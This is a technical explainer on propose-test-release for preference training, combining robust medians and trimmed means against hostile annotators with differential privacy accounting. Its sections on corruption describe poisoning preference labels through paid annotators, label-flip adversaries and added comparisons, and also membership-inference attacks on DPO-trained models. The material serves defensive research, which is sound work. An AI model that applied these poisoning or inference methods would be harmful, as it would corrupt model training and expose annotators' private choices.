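# Propose-test-release for learning from corrupted human feedback: robust aggregation and privacy accounting for annotators

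## Background: preference labels, robust averages and differential privacy

Preference training adjusts a language model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose a developer hires 301 annotators and gives each of them 100 comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two answers, and the annotator's choice of the better answer is recorded as a preference label. A competitor pays 15 of the annotators to favour answers that recommend its product, while the rest answer honestly. Some of the prompts touch on religion, drugs or politics, and none of the annotators wants an outsider with access to the finished model to work out what they chose.

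The developer therefore has two problems with the same 30,100 labels: the model may leak information about each annotator, and the fifteen may steer it. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies both problems together because someone may corrupt real labels during collection, and even honest labels can reveal sensitive personal information. One mechanism that might address both is propose-test-release, which Dwork and Lei (2008) introduced in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*. It publishes a robust statistic, such as a median, with little noise once a private test finds that one person's data could hardly change it. Researchers have published the parts needed to apply it to preference labels, but nobody seems to have tested them all together.

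### From a label to a trained model

A label records which answer won, not by how much. To get scores out of such data, trainers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

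where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. So at a gap of 1, about 27 of every 100 honest labels go to the answer with the lower score. A label against the majority is quite ordinary, and a trainer cannot find the fifteen hostile annotators just by looking for disagreement.

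A reward model is a network that learns to supply these scores. In the usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the trainer takes a fine-tuned language model, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters until the recorded labels are as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

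−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with y_w the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. This is the logistic loss, familiar from yes-or-no classification. Suppose the reward model already scores one answer 2 points above the other. A label that agrees with it costs 0.13, and a label the other way round costs 2.13, nearly seventeen times as much. Nothing in the formula separates an honest slip from a planted label, and either one counts for most when it contradicts a score the model is confident about.

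The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from its starting point, the reference model. The two stages are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the exact solution of the penalised problem: the best policy π, meaning the language model as a probability distribution over answers, takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that equation for the reward gives β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the loss for one comparison becomes

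−log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626.

*TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes the DPO objective as the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that the equivalence between the two methods rests on an implicit assumption. For corruption and privacy, their shared logistic loss matters more than exact equivalence. Zhou and colleagues proved that both methods reduce to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, provided that RLHF's reward is linear in those features and DPO's policy is log-linear in them. A defence designed for that regression should therefore work for either method.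 The proof does not extend to a full neural network, where the features change during training.

### Averages that resist wild values

Each training step combines contributions from many labels into one update, largely by averaging them. A plain average does not limit how much a single contribution can change that update.

Suppose each of seven annotators yields one number. The mean is their sum divided by seven, and the median is the middle value in sorted order. To compute a trimmed mean, the trainer drops the k smallest and k largest of the n values and averages the remaining n − 2k. Bun and Steinke (2019), in *Average-Case Averages*, treat the trimmed mean as intermediate between the mean and the median, since k = 0 gives the mean and trimming an odd number of values as much as possible leaves only the median. In the table, an adversary replaces the lowest honest values, one after another,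 with 800, and the trimmed mean drops one value at each end.

| Values after sorting | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 800 | 119 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 800, 800 | 232.9 | 165.2 | 7 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 800, 800, 800 | 346.6 | 324.2 | 8 |
| 6, 7, 8, 800, 800, 800, 800 | 460.1 | 483 | 800 |

With seven values, an adversary can move the mean arbitrarily far by replacing one of them, the trimmed mean by replacing two, and the median by replacing four. The smallest fraction of the data that must be replaced to do this is called the breakdown point. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) credits the finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s and gives 1/n for the mean and, for odd n, (n + 1)/(2n) for the median, which is 4/7 here. For a trimmed mean that drops the k smallest and k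 largest values, the formula in *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* reduces to (k + 1)/n, or 2/7 when k = 1. The breakdown point is still used, including for more complex objects. *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026) proves a breakdown point of essentially one half for a robust average of probability distributions.

With one number from each of the 301 annotators, a trimmed mean has to drop at least fifteen values at each end to prevent fifteen hostile ones from moving it arbitrarily far. Hostile values can still shift a robust average by a limited amount. Three planted values out of seven left the median finite but moved it from 5 to 8, the largest honest value. Similarly, fifteen planted values out of 301 can move the median by fifteen places in the sorted list, and the resulting error depends on how tightly the honest values cluster.

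In a robust analysis, no one person's data should change the result much, and Dwork and Lei saw that a private analysis needs something very similar. But a robust analysis is not necessarily private. If seven annotators each give a number, the median is one annotator's exact number, so a trainer who publishes it reveals that annotator's contribution.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure M. It concerns neighbouring datasets D and D′, which differ in one privacy unit. In the calculations below the unit is everything that one annotator contributed, and neighbours differ by replacing it. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

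Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy means that any output would have been nearly as likely if any one annotator had given entirely different answers. NIST, the US standards agency, says large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used it successfully. Vendors' privacy promises are uneven, so the agency has issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).

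At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so an output that has a 10% chance on one dataset can have up to a 27% chance on its neighbour when δ = 0. Suppose an observer knows every label except one annotator's and thinks two versions of that annotator's answers are equally likely. With δ = 0, seeing the output can raise the observer's confidence in one version from 50% to at most 73%. An observer who starts at 90% can reach 96%. So ε = 1 permits a real but limited gain in confidence. At ε = 5, confidence could rise from 50% to 99.3%, so the guarantee gives little protection against an observer who knows all the other labels.

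The parameter δ is an allowance for failure, and it has to be small. A procedure that picks one of the 301 annotators at random and publishes all of that person's labels satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/301, even though it gives that person no privacy. Requiring a δ of about 10⁻⁵ rules out this procedure.

The definition also deliberately allows some inferences. If an observer learns from the model that annotators generally prefer short answers, the observer can guess that any particular annotator does too, including one who never took part. The guarantee covers only what a person's own participation adds to the observer's knowledge.

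How does a trainer obtain such a guarantee for a number? Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper, gave the standard answer, which is to add random noise in proportion to the statistic's global sensitivity. For a statistic f this is the most that one privacy unit can change it on any dataset whatever:

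GS = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all pairs of neighbours D and D′.

Suppose all 301 annotators see the same comparison and the trainer counts the votes for the first answer. Replacing one annotator changes the count by at most 1, so the global sensitivity (GS) is 1.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density proportional to exp(−|z|/b), where the scale b is GS/ε. The true answers on neighbouring datasets differ by at most GS, so the density at any given output changes by a factor of at most exp(GS/b) = e^ε, and δ can be zero. For the vote count at ε = 1, the scale is 1, so about 95% of the time the noise is at most three votes in either direction, which is small relative to the total of 301 votes.

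The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise instead. If its standard deviation is s times the global sensitivity, the bounds in Bun and Steinke give, for any δ above zero,

ε = 1/(2s²) + √(2·ln(1/δ))/s.

With s = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this comes to about 0.98. Laplace noise does better for a single number, achieving ε = 1 with a standard deviation of only 1.4 times the sensitivity. Gaussian noise has the advantage for long vectors. The Laplace mechanism needs noise in proportion to the sum of the changes in all coordinates, while Gaussian noise can be scaled to the Euclidean length of the change, as *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) explains. If one annotator can shift each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.01, the sum is 100 and the length is 1. Updates to a language model can have millions of coordinates, so private training normally uses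 Gaussian noise. Training adds this noise thousands of times, and the privacy losses accumulate. Rényi differential privacy is the usual way to add them up.

Further processing of a private output does not weaken its privacy guarantee, provided the processing does not use the labels again. For any such processing step g, the event that g(M(D)) lands in some set is also an event about M(D), and the inequality already covers every such event. If the reward model is private, the developer can therefore use it to train a language model on unrelated prompts, compress the result and sell access to it, all under the original ε and δ. But a developer who trains five private reward models and keeps the one that best fits the annotators' labels has used those labels again, and has to account for the additional privacy loss.

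### The median's worst case and its ordinary case

The median's global sensitivity is too high for it to be published usefully with Laplace noise, though it otherwise seems a natural choice. Nissim and colleagues consider values in a bounded range, say from 0 to 100. The median of 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 is 0, but replacing one of the zeros with 100 changes it to 100. Since one person can move the median across the entire range, its global sensitivity is 100. Adding annotators does not reduce this sensitivity, because the same jump can occur with 301 of them, if 151 values are 0 and 150 are 100. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise would have scale 100, while the median itself can only lie between 0 and 100.

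The mean has a much lower global sensitivity. Replacing one of 301 values in the same range changes it by at most 100/301, or about 0.33. The median therefore needs 301 times as much noise as the mean, even though it is more robust, because global sensitivity is determined by the worst possible dataset, where replacing one value can move the median by the full 100.

Most datasets are unlike that worst case. When one value changes, the median moves by at most the larger of the gaps between it and the values on either side. This bound is 1 for the values 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. For 301 values spread evenly between 40 and 60, it is 0.067, about 1,500 times smaller than the global sensitivity. Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022) likewise observe in *Rényi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release* that adding or removing one point hardly changes robust statistics, such as the interquartile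 range, when the data are drawn independently from natural distributions.

The exception is data with a gap around the median. Dwork and Lei show that one person's influence on the median shrinks as the dataset grows if the underlying distribution has some density at the median, but may not shrink otherwise. Annotators who split over a contested question could produce such a gap even if they all answer honestly. If 151 of them give ratings near 10 and 150 give ratings near 90, one annotator switching from the low group to the high group moves the median from near 10 to near 90.

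## Deciding whom to protect and what corruption to expect

Before choosing an algorithm, the developer with 301 annotators has to decide what the privacy guarantee will hide, who may see the raw labels, and how the data might be corrupted. A privacy figure means little without those decisions. For example, an ε of 1 for a single label protects an annotator far less than an ε of 1 for all 100 of their labels.

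### What the guarantee hides

The smallest sensible privacy unit is one preference label. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call two records neighbours if they have the same prompt and answers but opposite labels, and treat all the text as public. This unit fits OpenAI's summarization dataset, where the prompts are public Reddit posts and a language model wrote the candidate summaries, so only the choices are sensitive. It fits best if each annotator gives just one label.

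Protecting only the label makes private training much easier. Let v be the gradient of log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which depends on the texts and the current model but not on the label. The DPO gradient for a comparison is −βψv, where ψ is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite choice. Reversing the label changes the gradient to β(1 − ψ)v. The two gradients differ by βv whatever ψ is, so a private method only has to randomize the gradient along one known direction. Jiang and colleagues used this fact to train a 3-billion-parameter model that ranked 63.6% of test comparisons correctly at ε = 1, against 64.8% without privacy. Standard private training, which also protects the text, reached only 55% even at ε = 16.

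Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred answers alone, which leaks the labels before any private step begins. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning equally on both answers.

Label privacy is not enough when the prompt itself is sensitive, and the unit of privacy should then be the whole comparison. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks a chatbot about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The prompt contains no name, but the details together could identify its author. Cho and Sun associate label privacy with annotators and whole-comparison privacy with end users. One person can be both, as in ChatGPT's comparison mode, the subject of *Users as Annotators* (2025), where users choose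 between two answers to their own query.

If people give many labels each, the unit of privacy protection should be everything one annotator contributed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, imagine investment advisers who reveal their strategies and appetite for risk when they judge a model's recommendations. A hundred such choices could reveal far more about an adviser than one. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also cautions that an annotator's repeated behaviour may reflect demographic, cultural or ideological patterns. A per-label guarantee also weakens as labels accumulate, so an ε of 0.1 for each label can amount to an ε of 10 for a hundred labels.

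In the version that Zhang and colleagues adopt, neighbouring datasets can differ in any or all of one annotator's labels, while the prompts and answers stay public. This suits the running example if the developer supplies the prompts. It hides what an annotator chose but not the fact that the annotator took part. If annotators write their own prompts, the unit of privacy has to include those too.

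### Who may see the raw labels

Under central trust, the trainer holds the raw labels and adds noise during training. The privacy guarantee then protects against outsiders who see the finished model, but not against an employee who copies the database or a labelling company that keeps its own records.

Under local trust, the annotator's device randomizes each label before sending it, so only the annotator sees the true label. The usual method, randomized response, flips about 27% of labels at ε = 1. If the same ε has to cover 100 labels from one person, the method flips 49.75% of them, which leaves very little signal.

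Local trust also lets hostile annotators gain extra weight by bypassing the randomizer. Suppose all 301 annotators vote +1 or −1 on one comparison through a randomizer with ε = 1. Random flipping shrinks the average vote, so the trainer corrects for it by multiplying every received vote by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), or 2.16. If a hostile annotator lies to the randomizer, the lie is flipped as often as anyone else's answer and counts as one vote on average after the correction. But a false vote sent directly to the trainer is never flipped and counts as 2.16 votes, so fifteen annotators who did this would have the weight of about 32 honest ones.

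Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, found the same asymmetry in preference training, where their error bounds are worse when corruption comes after randomization than before it. Under central trust, where corruption can only precede the privacy step, their bounds simply add the error from privacy to the error from corruption. Propose-test-release needs central trust in any case, because its test runs on the actual data.

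### What trained models have leaked

Most of the measured evidence comes from membership-inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. Researchers usually score an attack by the probability that it ranks a random training example above a random one from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

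*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack for preference data. For each answer, the attack divides the trained model's probability by the reference model's, then subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the chosen answer's. A large difference suggests that the model trained on that comparison. On pairs of Stack Exchange answers, the attack scored 0.93 against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO. It scored 0.52 against the same model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. Six other models gave nearly the same results. PPO also achieved higher reward than DPO.

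The attacker needs the reference model or something close to it. A model of a different size from the same family still gave scores of 0.86 and 0.88. The task mattered more, and on film reviews, where the model only had to learn to prefer positive sentiment, the score against the DPO-trained Mistral was just 0.56. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the task being easy, since the model had largely learned it within a fifth of a pass through the data.

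A model can also reproduce its training text outright. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tested this with synthetic Python programs. They counted a program as memorized if the trained model completed it almost exactly and a control model that had never seen it did not. When they fine-tuned directly on the programs, the model memorized 17.6% of them, compared with 0.9% when they used the programs to train a reward model instead. With identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO, models of two sizes memorized 18.2% and 19.5%. Those models came from a different family, so the comparison with the reward-model route is not exact, but the gap is large and agrees with the membership results.

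Both experiments use text, so the people to protect are mainly those who wrote it. Readers' votes determined which answer counted as preferred in the Stack Exchange data, and sentiment determined the preference in the film reviews, so neither dataset had an individual annotator to expose.

Jiang and colleagues tested an attack that targets the annotator more directly. The attacker knows the prompt and both answers and has to guess which one the annotator preferred. To separate memorized labels from good guesses, the attack compares the trained model with one that never saw the labels. Ordinary DPO did leave traces of individual labels, with a memorization advantage between 7.4 and 9.8 on three datasets, compared with between 0.5 and 1.2 for four private methods at ε = 1.

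To learn about a person, an attacker would also have to know which labels came from the same annotator. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), each annotator's survey answers, taken together, predicted their race and gender substantially better than chance. But that prediction used raw answers, and none of these experiments recovered one annotator's habits from a trained model. The case for annotator-level privacy is therefore inferred from separate findings.

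A trainer also should not rely on a reward model to prevent leakage. Many systems generate several answers and return the one that the reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that small shifts in the scores change how often each answer wins, and that this leakage builds up over many queries. PPO's score of 0.52 means only that one kind of attack failed, which is much weaker than a guarantee.

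### How labels go wrong

The mildest corruption model is random flipping, in which each label reverses with probability η regardless of its content. If 52% of honest annotators prefer answer A and η = 5%, A's expected share falls to 51.8%. When η is below one half, random flipping moves the expected vote towards a tie but never changes the expected winner.

Zhou and colleagues use Huber contamination, which is a harsher model. Each label independently comes from an arbitrary bad source with probability η and from an honest annotator otherwise. The bad source can behave differently on each comparison but cannot choose which labels it supplies. If it always votes for B, A's expected share falls from 52% to 49.4%, and A loses.

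A still stronger adversary inspects the whole dataset before choosing which labels to alter, as someone with write access to the developer's database could. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) limits such an adversary to K flips. It also shows that the possible impact of each flip can be calculated before training, which helps a defender decide what to discard but would help an attacker just as much.

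The fifteen paid annotators, by contrast, control all of their own labels but no one else's. Ordinary users who submit feedback can have the same kind of control, as the attackers do in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025).

These two adversaries can do very different amounts of harm, even though η is about 5% for both. Suppose the 30,100 labels consist of five votes on each of 6,020 comparisons. An adversary who can alter any 1,500 labels can reverse 500 unanimous comparisons by flipping three votes on each. Fifteen hostile annotators also control 1,500 labels, but if the developer assigns annotators at random, they will form a majority on only about six comparisons. They can tip others where the honest annotators disagree, but they cannot concentrate their votes where they would do most harm, as they could if annotators picked their own comparisons.

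Robust aggregation also offers weaker protection if hostile annotators can write prompts. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes attackers who alter existing labels from those who add new comparisons. A hostile annotator who writes prompts can raise a subject that no honest annotator covers, leaving no honest votes to counter the hostile ones.

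Honest annotators also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or very similar content, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot conversations, they report 20% in the main text and 55% in an appendix, so the PluriHarms figure is safer to use. One PRISM annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

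These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated majority votes by panels of five. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from full-pool panels on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Their headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

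Some of this may be due to the consistency measure, which compared the spread of a person's ratings within a topic, such as self-harm, with the spread across random sets of the same person's ratings. An annotator who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones on a single topic would look inconsistent by that measure. The data are also ratings, not choices between two answers, and whether filtering improves a reward model remains untested. Even so, it is probably too strong to assume that honest errors are random flips, and a five-person majority is an unreliable standard for identifying hostile annotators.

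### What real datasets record

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that resembles the running example. It has 3,603 annotators in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest 249, so protecting every annotator requires either accounting for a few very large contributions or capping them. The instructions guided annotators to talk to the model about something related to their values, so the prompts need protection as much as the labels.

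Other datasets rule out annotator-level privacy. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of 161,000 dialogues, gives two answers and one label for each dialogue and does not identify the annotator. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has 385,000 labels but no annotators in the usual sense. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the dataset's creators inferred each preference from Reddit scores, treating a comment as better than its rival if it was posted later and still scored higher.

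Votes per comparison are also scarce. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in datasets with diverse annotators, each annotator often rates a separate set of answers, so there are no votes to aggregate. HelpSteer2 does have several ratings per answer, but its publishers first released only the mean scores from five annotators and added the individual annotations later, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Computing a median or a trimmed mean requires the individual annotations.

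Annotator identifiers are often missing for a good reason, since collecting them may raise privacy concerns on sensitive tasks (*When the Majority is Wrong*, 2023). But the trainer only has to know which labels came from the same person, not who that person is, so an unpublished random code for each annotator is enough. Without such codes, the developer can neither promise privacy for a person's whole contribution nor limit a hostile annotator's total influence.

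The table sets out what each choice requires.

| Choice | When it fits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one label | Public text, about one label per person | No earlier training step that uses the labels without protection |
| Hide one comparison | Users' own prompts, about one per person | Noise that masks the text as well as the label |
| Hide everything from one annotator | Many labels per person | A code linking each person's labels, and a limit on their number |
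| Central trust | Annotators trust the developer with raw labels | Secure storage, including at any labelling company |
| Local trust | Annotators trust nobody | Randomization on the annotator's device, and many more labels |
| Random flips | Careless but unbiased mistakes | An estimate of the flip rate |
| Huber contamination | Bad labels that strike at random | An upper limit on the share of bad labels |
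| Adversary who inspects the data | Someone can edit the database | An upper limit on the number of altered labels |
| Hostile annotators | Paid or fake participants | A code for each annotator, random assignment, and an upper limit on the hostile share |

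## How propose-test-release works, and why it is private

On most datasets, replacing one annotator's rating barely moves the median, yet the median's global sensitivity is the full width of the rating scale. Nissim and colleagues introduced a measure for the dataset at hand. The local sensitivity of a statistic f at a dataset D is the most that replacing one privacy unit can change it, starting from D:

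LS(D) = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all neighbours D′ of D.

The global sensitivity is the largest local sensitivity of any dataset. In the examples below, 101 annotators each rate one answer from 0 to 100. The privacy unit is one annotator's rating, so two datasets are neighbours if replacing one rating turns one dataset into the other.

### Noise that gives an annotator away

Adding Laplace noise of scale LS(D)/ε does not guarantee privacy, as an example adapted from Nissim and colleagues shows. Suppose an observer knows that 51 annotators gave a rating of 0 and 49 gave 100, and wants to learn whether the last annotator gave 0 or 100. The median is the 51st value in sorted order, so it is 0 either way.

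If the last annotator gave 0, there are 52 zeros. Replacing any one rating still leaves at least 51, so the local sensitivity is 0, the trainer adds no noise and the published answer is exactly 0. If the last annotator gave 100, there are only 51 zeros. Replacing one of them with 100 would move the median to 100, so the local sensitivity is 100 and the published answer is almost certainly not 0. An observer can therefore infer the last annotator's rating from a single output. The event "the output is not 0" has probability 0 on one dataset and 1 on its neighbour, which violates the definition's inequality for every ε unless δ = 1.

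The same problem arises with less extreme datasets. If two neighbouring datasets have the same median but the noise has scale 1 on one and scale 2 on the other, an output 20 points from the median is about 11,000 times as likely on the second. The noise scale reveals information about the data, so it needs protection too.

Nissim and colleagues' remedy, smooth sensitivity, scales the noise to an upper bound on local sensitivity that changes little between neighbouring datasets. Propose-test-release instead fixes the size of the noise in advance, then privately checks whether it is large enough.

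### The procedure

In the form now usual in textbooks, the method of Dwork and Lei has five steps.

1. The trainer proposes a bound τ on the local sensitivity before looking at the data.
2. The trainer computes the safety margin Δ(D), the smallest number of ratings that would have to change to reach a dataset whose local sensitivity exceeds τ. If the local sensitivity of D already exceeds τ, the margin is 0.
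3. The trainer adds Laplace noise of scale b to the margin.
4. The trainer compares the noisy margin with the pass threshold, b·ln(1/(2δ0)).
5. If the noisy margin is above the threshold, the trainer publishes f(D) with noise scaled to τ, for instance Laplace noise of scale τ/ε_r, where ε_r is the privacy loss allowed for the release. Otherwise the trainer publishes only a refusal, usually written ⊥.

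The threshold follows from the tail of the Laplace distribution. Noise of scale b exceeds b·t with probability ½e^(−t), so it exceeds b·ln(1/(2δ0)) with probability δ0. With b = 1 and δ0 = 10⁻⁵, the threshold is 10.8, and a dataset with a margin of 0 passes on average once in 100,000 attempts.

The trainer counts changes instead of checking directly whether LS(D) is at most τ because the result of that check can flip when one annotator changes a rating. In the example above, the local sensitivity jumped from 0 to 100, so hiding it would take as much noise as hiding the median itself. Counting changes avoids the jump but makes the test more demanding, since, as Bun and Steinke point out, the proposed bound has to hold for all nearby datasets as well as the actual one.

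The bound proposed in step 1 must not be computed from the ratings without privacy protection, because the noise would then depend on the data again. Dwork and Lei allow either a default value or one based on an earlier private computation. For the median, they first estimate the interquartile range privately and use it to set the bound.

### Why one annotator can change the margin by at most one

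Let D and D′ be neighbours, and suppose that changing 12 ratings in D′ produces a dataset whose local sensitivity exceeds τ. One change turns D into D′, and 12 more produce that same dataset, so Δ(D) is at most 13. The same argument works in the other direction, so the margins Δ(D) and Δ(D′) differ by at most 1.

This argument holds for any statistic. Wang and colleagues note that the margin has a global sensitivity of 1 even when the statistic's own global sensitivity is enormous. Adding Laplace noise of scale b to the margin therefore makes the result (1/b, 0)-differentially private. Comparing this noisy margin with a fixed threshold is post-processing, so the decision to release or refuse has the same protection.

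Computing the margin can be much harder than protecting it, because in principle the trainer has to search all possible datasets for the nearest unstable one. Nissim and colleagues constructed a function whose local sensitivity depends on whether a logical formula has a solution, so even computing that function's local sensitivity is intractable. Dwork and Lei left open how hard it is in general to find the distance to a high-sensitivity dataset. The method is practical only for statistics that have a shortcut for computing the margin, such as the median.

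### The privacy guarantee

A dataset is stable if its local sensitivity is at most τ. We write (ε_r, δ_r) for the privacy loss of the release step when the statistic changes by at most τ. With Laplace noise of scale τ/ε_r, δ_r is zero. The proof takes two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, and considers two cases: at least one of them is stable, or neither is.

Suppose neither is. The noise in the release step may then be too small to hide the difference between f(D) and f(D′), so a release could expose the annotator. But both margins are 0, so the noisy margin has exactly the same distribution on both datasets and a refusal is equally likely on each. The only danger is a wrong pass, which has probability δ0. For every set S of outputs,

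Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ0.

Now suppose at least one of the two is stable, say D. Its local sensitivity is a maximum over all its neighbours, including D′, so |f(D) − f(D′)| ≤ τ. It makes no difference whether D′ is stable too. The release noise was designed for a change of this size, so the loss from the release is at most (ε_r, δ_r). The chance of passing differs between the two datasets by a factor of at most e^(1/b). For any set S of published values, multiplying the two factors gives

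Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(1/b + ε_r) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ_r,

and for a refusal the factor e^(1/b) is enough.

The whole procedure is therefore differentially private with ε = 1/b + ε_r. Wang and colleagues give δ as δ0 + δ_r, which is safe, but if a failed test always leads to a refusal, the larger of the two is enough, because a given pair of neighbours falls into only one of the cases. With b = 1, ε_r = 1, Laplace release noise and δ0 = 10⁻⁵, the procedure has ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The proof makes no assumption about where the ratings came from, so unusual or hostile data cannot weaken the guarantee, though they can make the procedure refuse.

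Theorem 4.2 of Wang and colleagues states this result for Gaussian release noise, with two misprints that matter to anyone who copies the formula into code. It gives the test's loss as e^(1/b), where the correct value is 1/b. It also multiplies by the noise level in the Gaussian term, where it should divide. If the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of s times τ, the corrected total is

ε = 1/b + √(2·ln(1.25/δ_r))/s,

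where the Gaussian term is valid for values up to 1. At b = 1, s = 5 and δ_r = 10⁻⁵ this comes to 1.97, while the printed version gives 26.9. The printed version cannot be right, since under it the privacy loss would grow as the trainer added more Gaussian noise.

### A median that passes and a median that fails

To find the median's safety margin, the trainer needs its largest possible local sensitivity after r ratings have changed. Sort the n ratings as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, with n odd and the median at position m = (n + 1)/2. Nissim and colleagues proved that the largest local sensitivity within r replacements is

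A(r) = max (x_(m+t) − x_(m+t−r−1)), over t = 0, 1, …, r + 1,

where positions below 1 count as the bottom of the scale and positions above n as the top.

A(r) is the width of the widest run of r + 2 consecutive ratings that includes the median. An adversary can move the r ratings between the run's two end ratings to the ends of the scale, those ranked below the median to 0 and the rest to 100. The median is then on one edge of an empty gap, and changing one more rating moves it to the other edge. The safety margin is the smallest r for which A(r) exceeds τ.

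Suppose the 101 ratings are evenly spaced from 40 to 60 (40, 40.2, 40.4 and so on), so the median is 50. Any r + 2 consecutive ratings span 0.2(r + 1) points, so A(r) = 0.2(r + 1) for r up to 49. The table shows the results for several values of τ, with b = 1, δ0 = 10⁻⁵ and ε_r = 1.

| Proposed bound τ | Safety margin Δ | Chance of passing | Scale of the release noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.003% | 0.2 |
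| 1 | 5 | 0.15% | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 22% | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 99.2% | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 99.995% | 4 |

The actual local sensitivity is 0.2, but a trainer who proposed exactly that would almost never get an answer. Shoham and Ligett (2025), in *Differentially private ratio statistics*, make the same observation about a slightly stricter version of the test, in which proposing the exact local sensitivity gives a margin of zero. The proposed bound has to be larger, here about fifteen times the true value. At τ = 3, the published median is within 9 points of the true median about 95% of the time.

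An error of nine points is large for ratings that span only 20, but noise scaled to the global sensitivity would be far worse, with a scale of 50 at the same total ε of 2. The mean would need a scale of only about 0.5, so a trainer with 101 ratings on a bounded scale would choose the median for its robustness and accept more noise. The noise shrinks as the number of annotators grows. With 301 ratings spread evenly over the same range, τ = 1 already gives a margin of 15, and the noise is a third as large.

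Now suppose the annotators split over a contested answer, with 51 ratings spread evenly between 5 and 15 and 50 between 85 and 95. One annotator who switches groups can move the median from 15 to 85, so the local sensitivity far exceeds τ = 3 and the margin is 0. The test blocks the release in all but one of 100,000 attempts. It should, because noise of scale 3 would not hide which side of the gap the median is on, and that depends on a single annotator.

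The test can also fail when a clear majority agrees. With 60 low ratings and 41 high ones, the median is well inside the lower camp, but nine changes would produce the 51–50 split, so the margin is 9 and the test passes only 8% of the time. The split would have to be 66 to 35 for the margin to reach 15, as it did with the clustered ratings.

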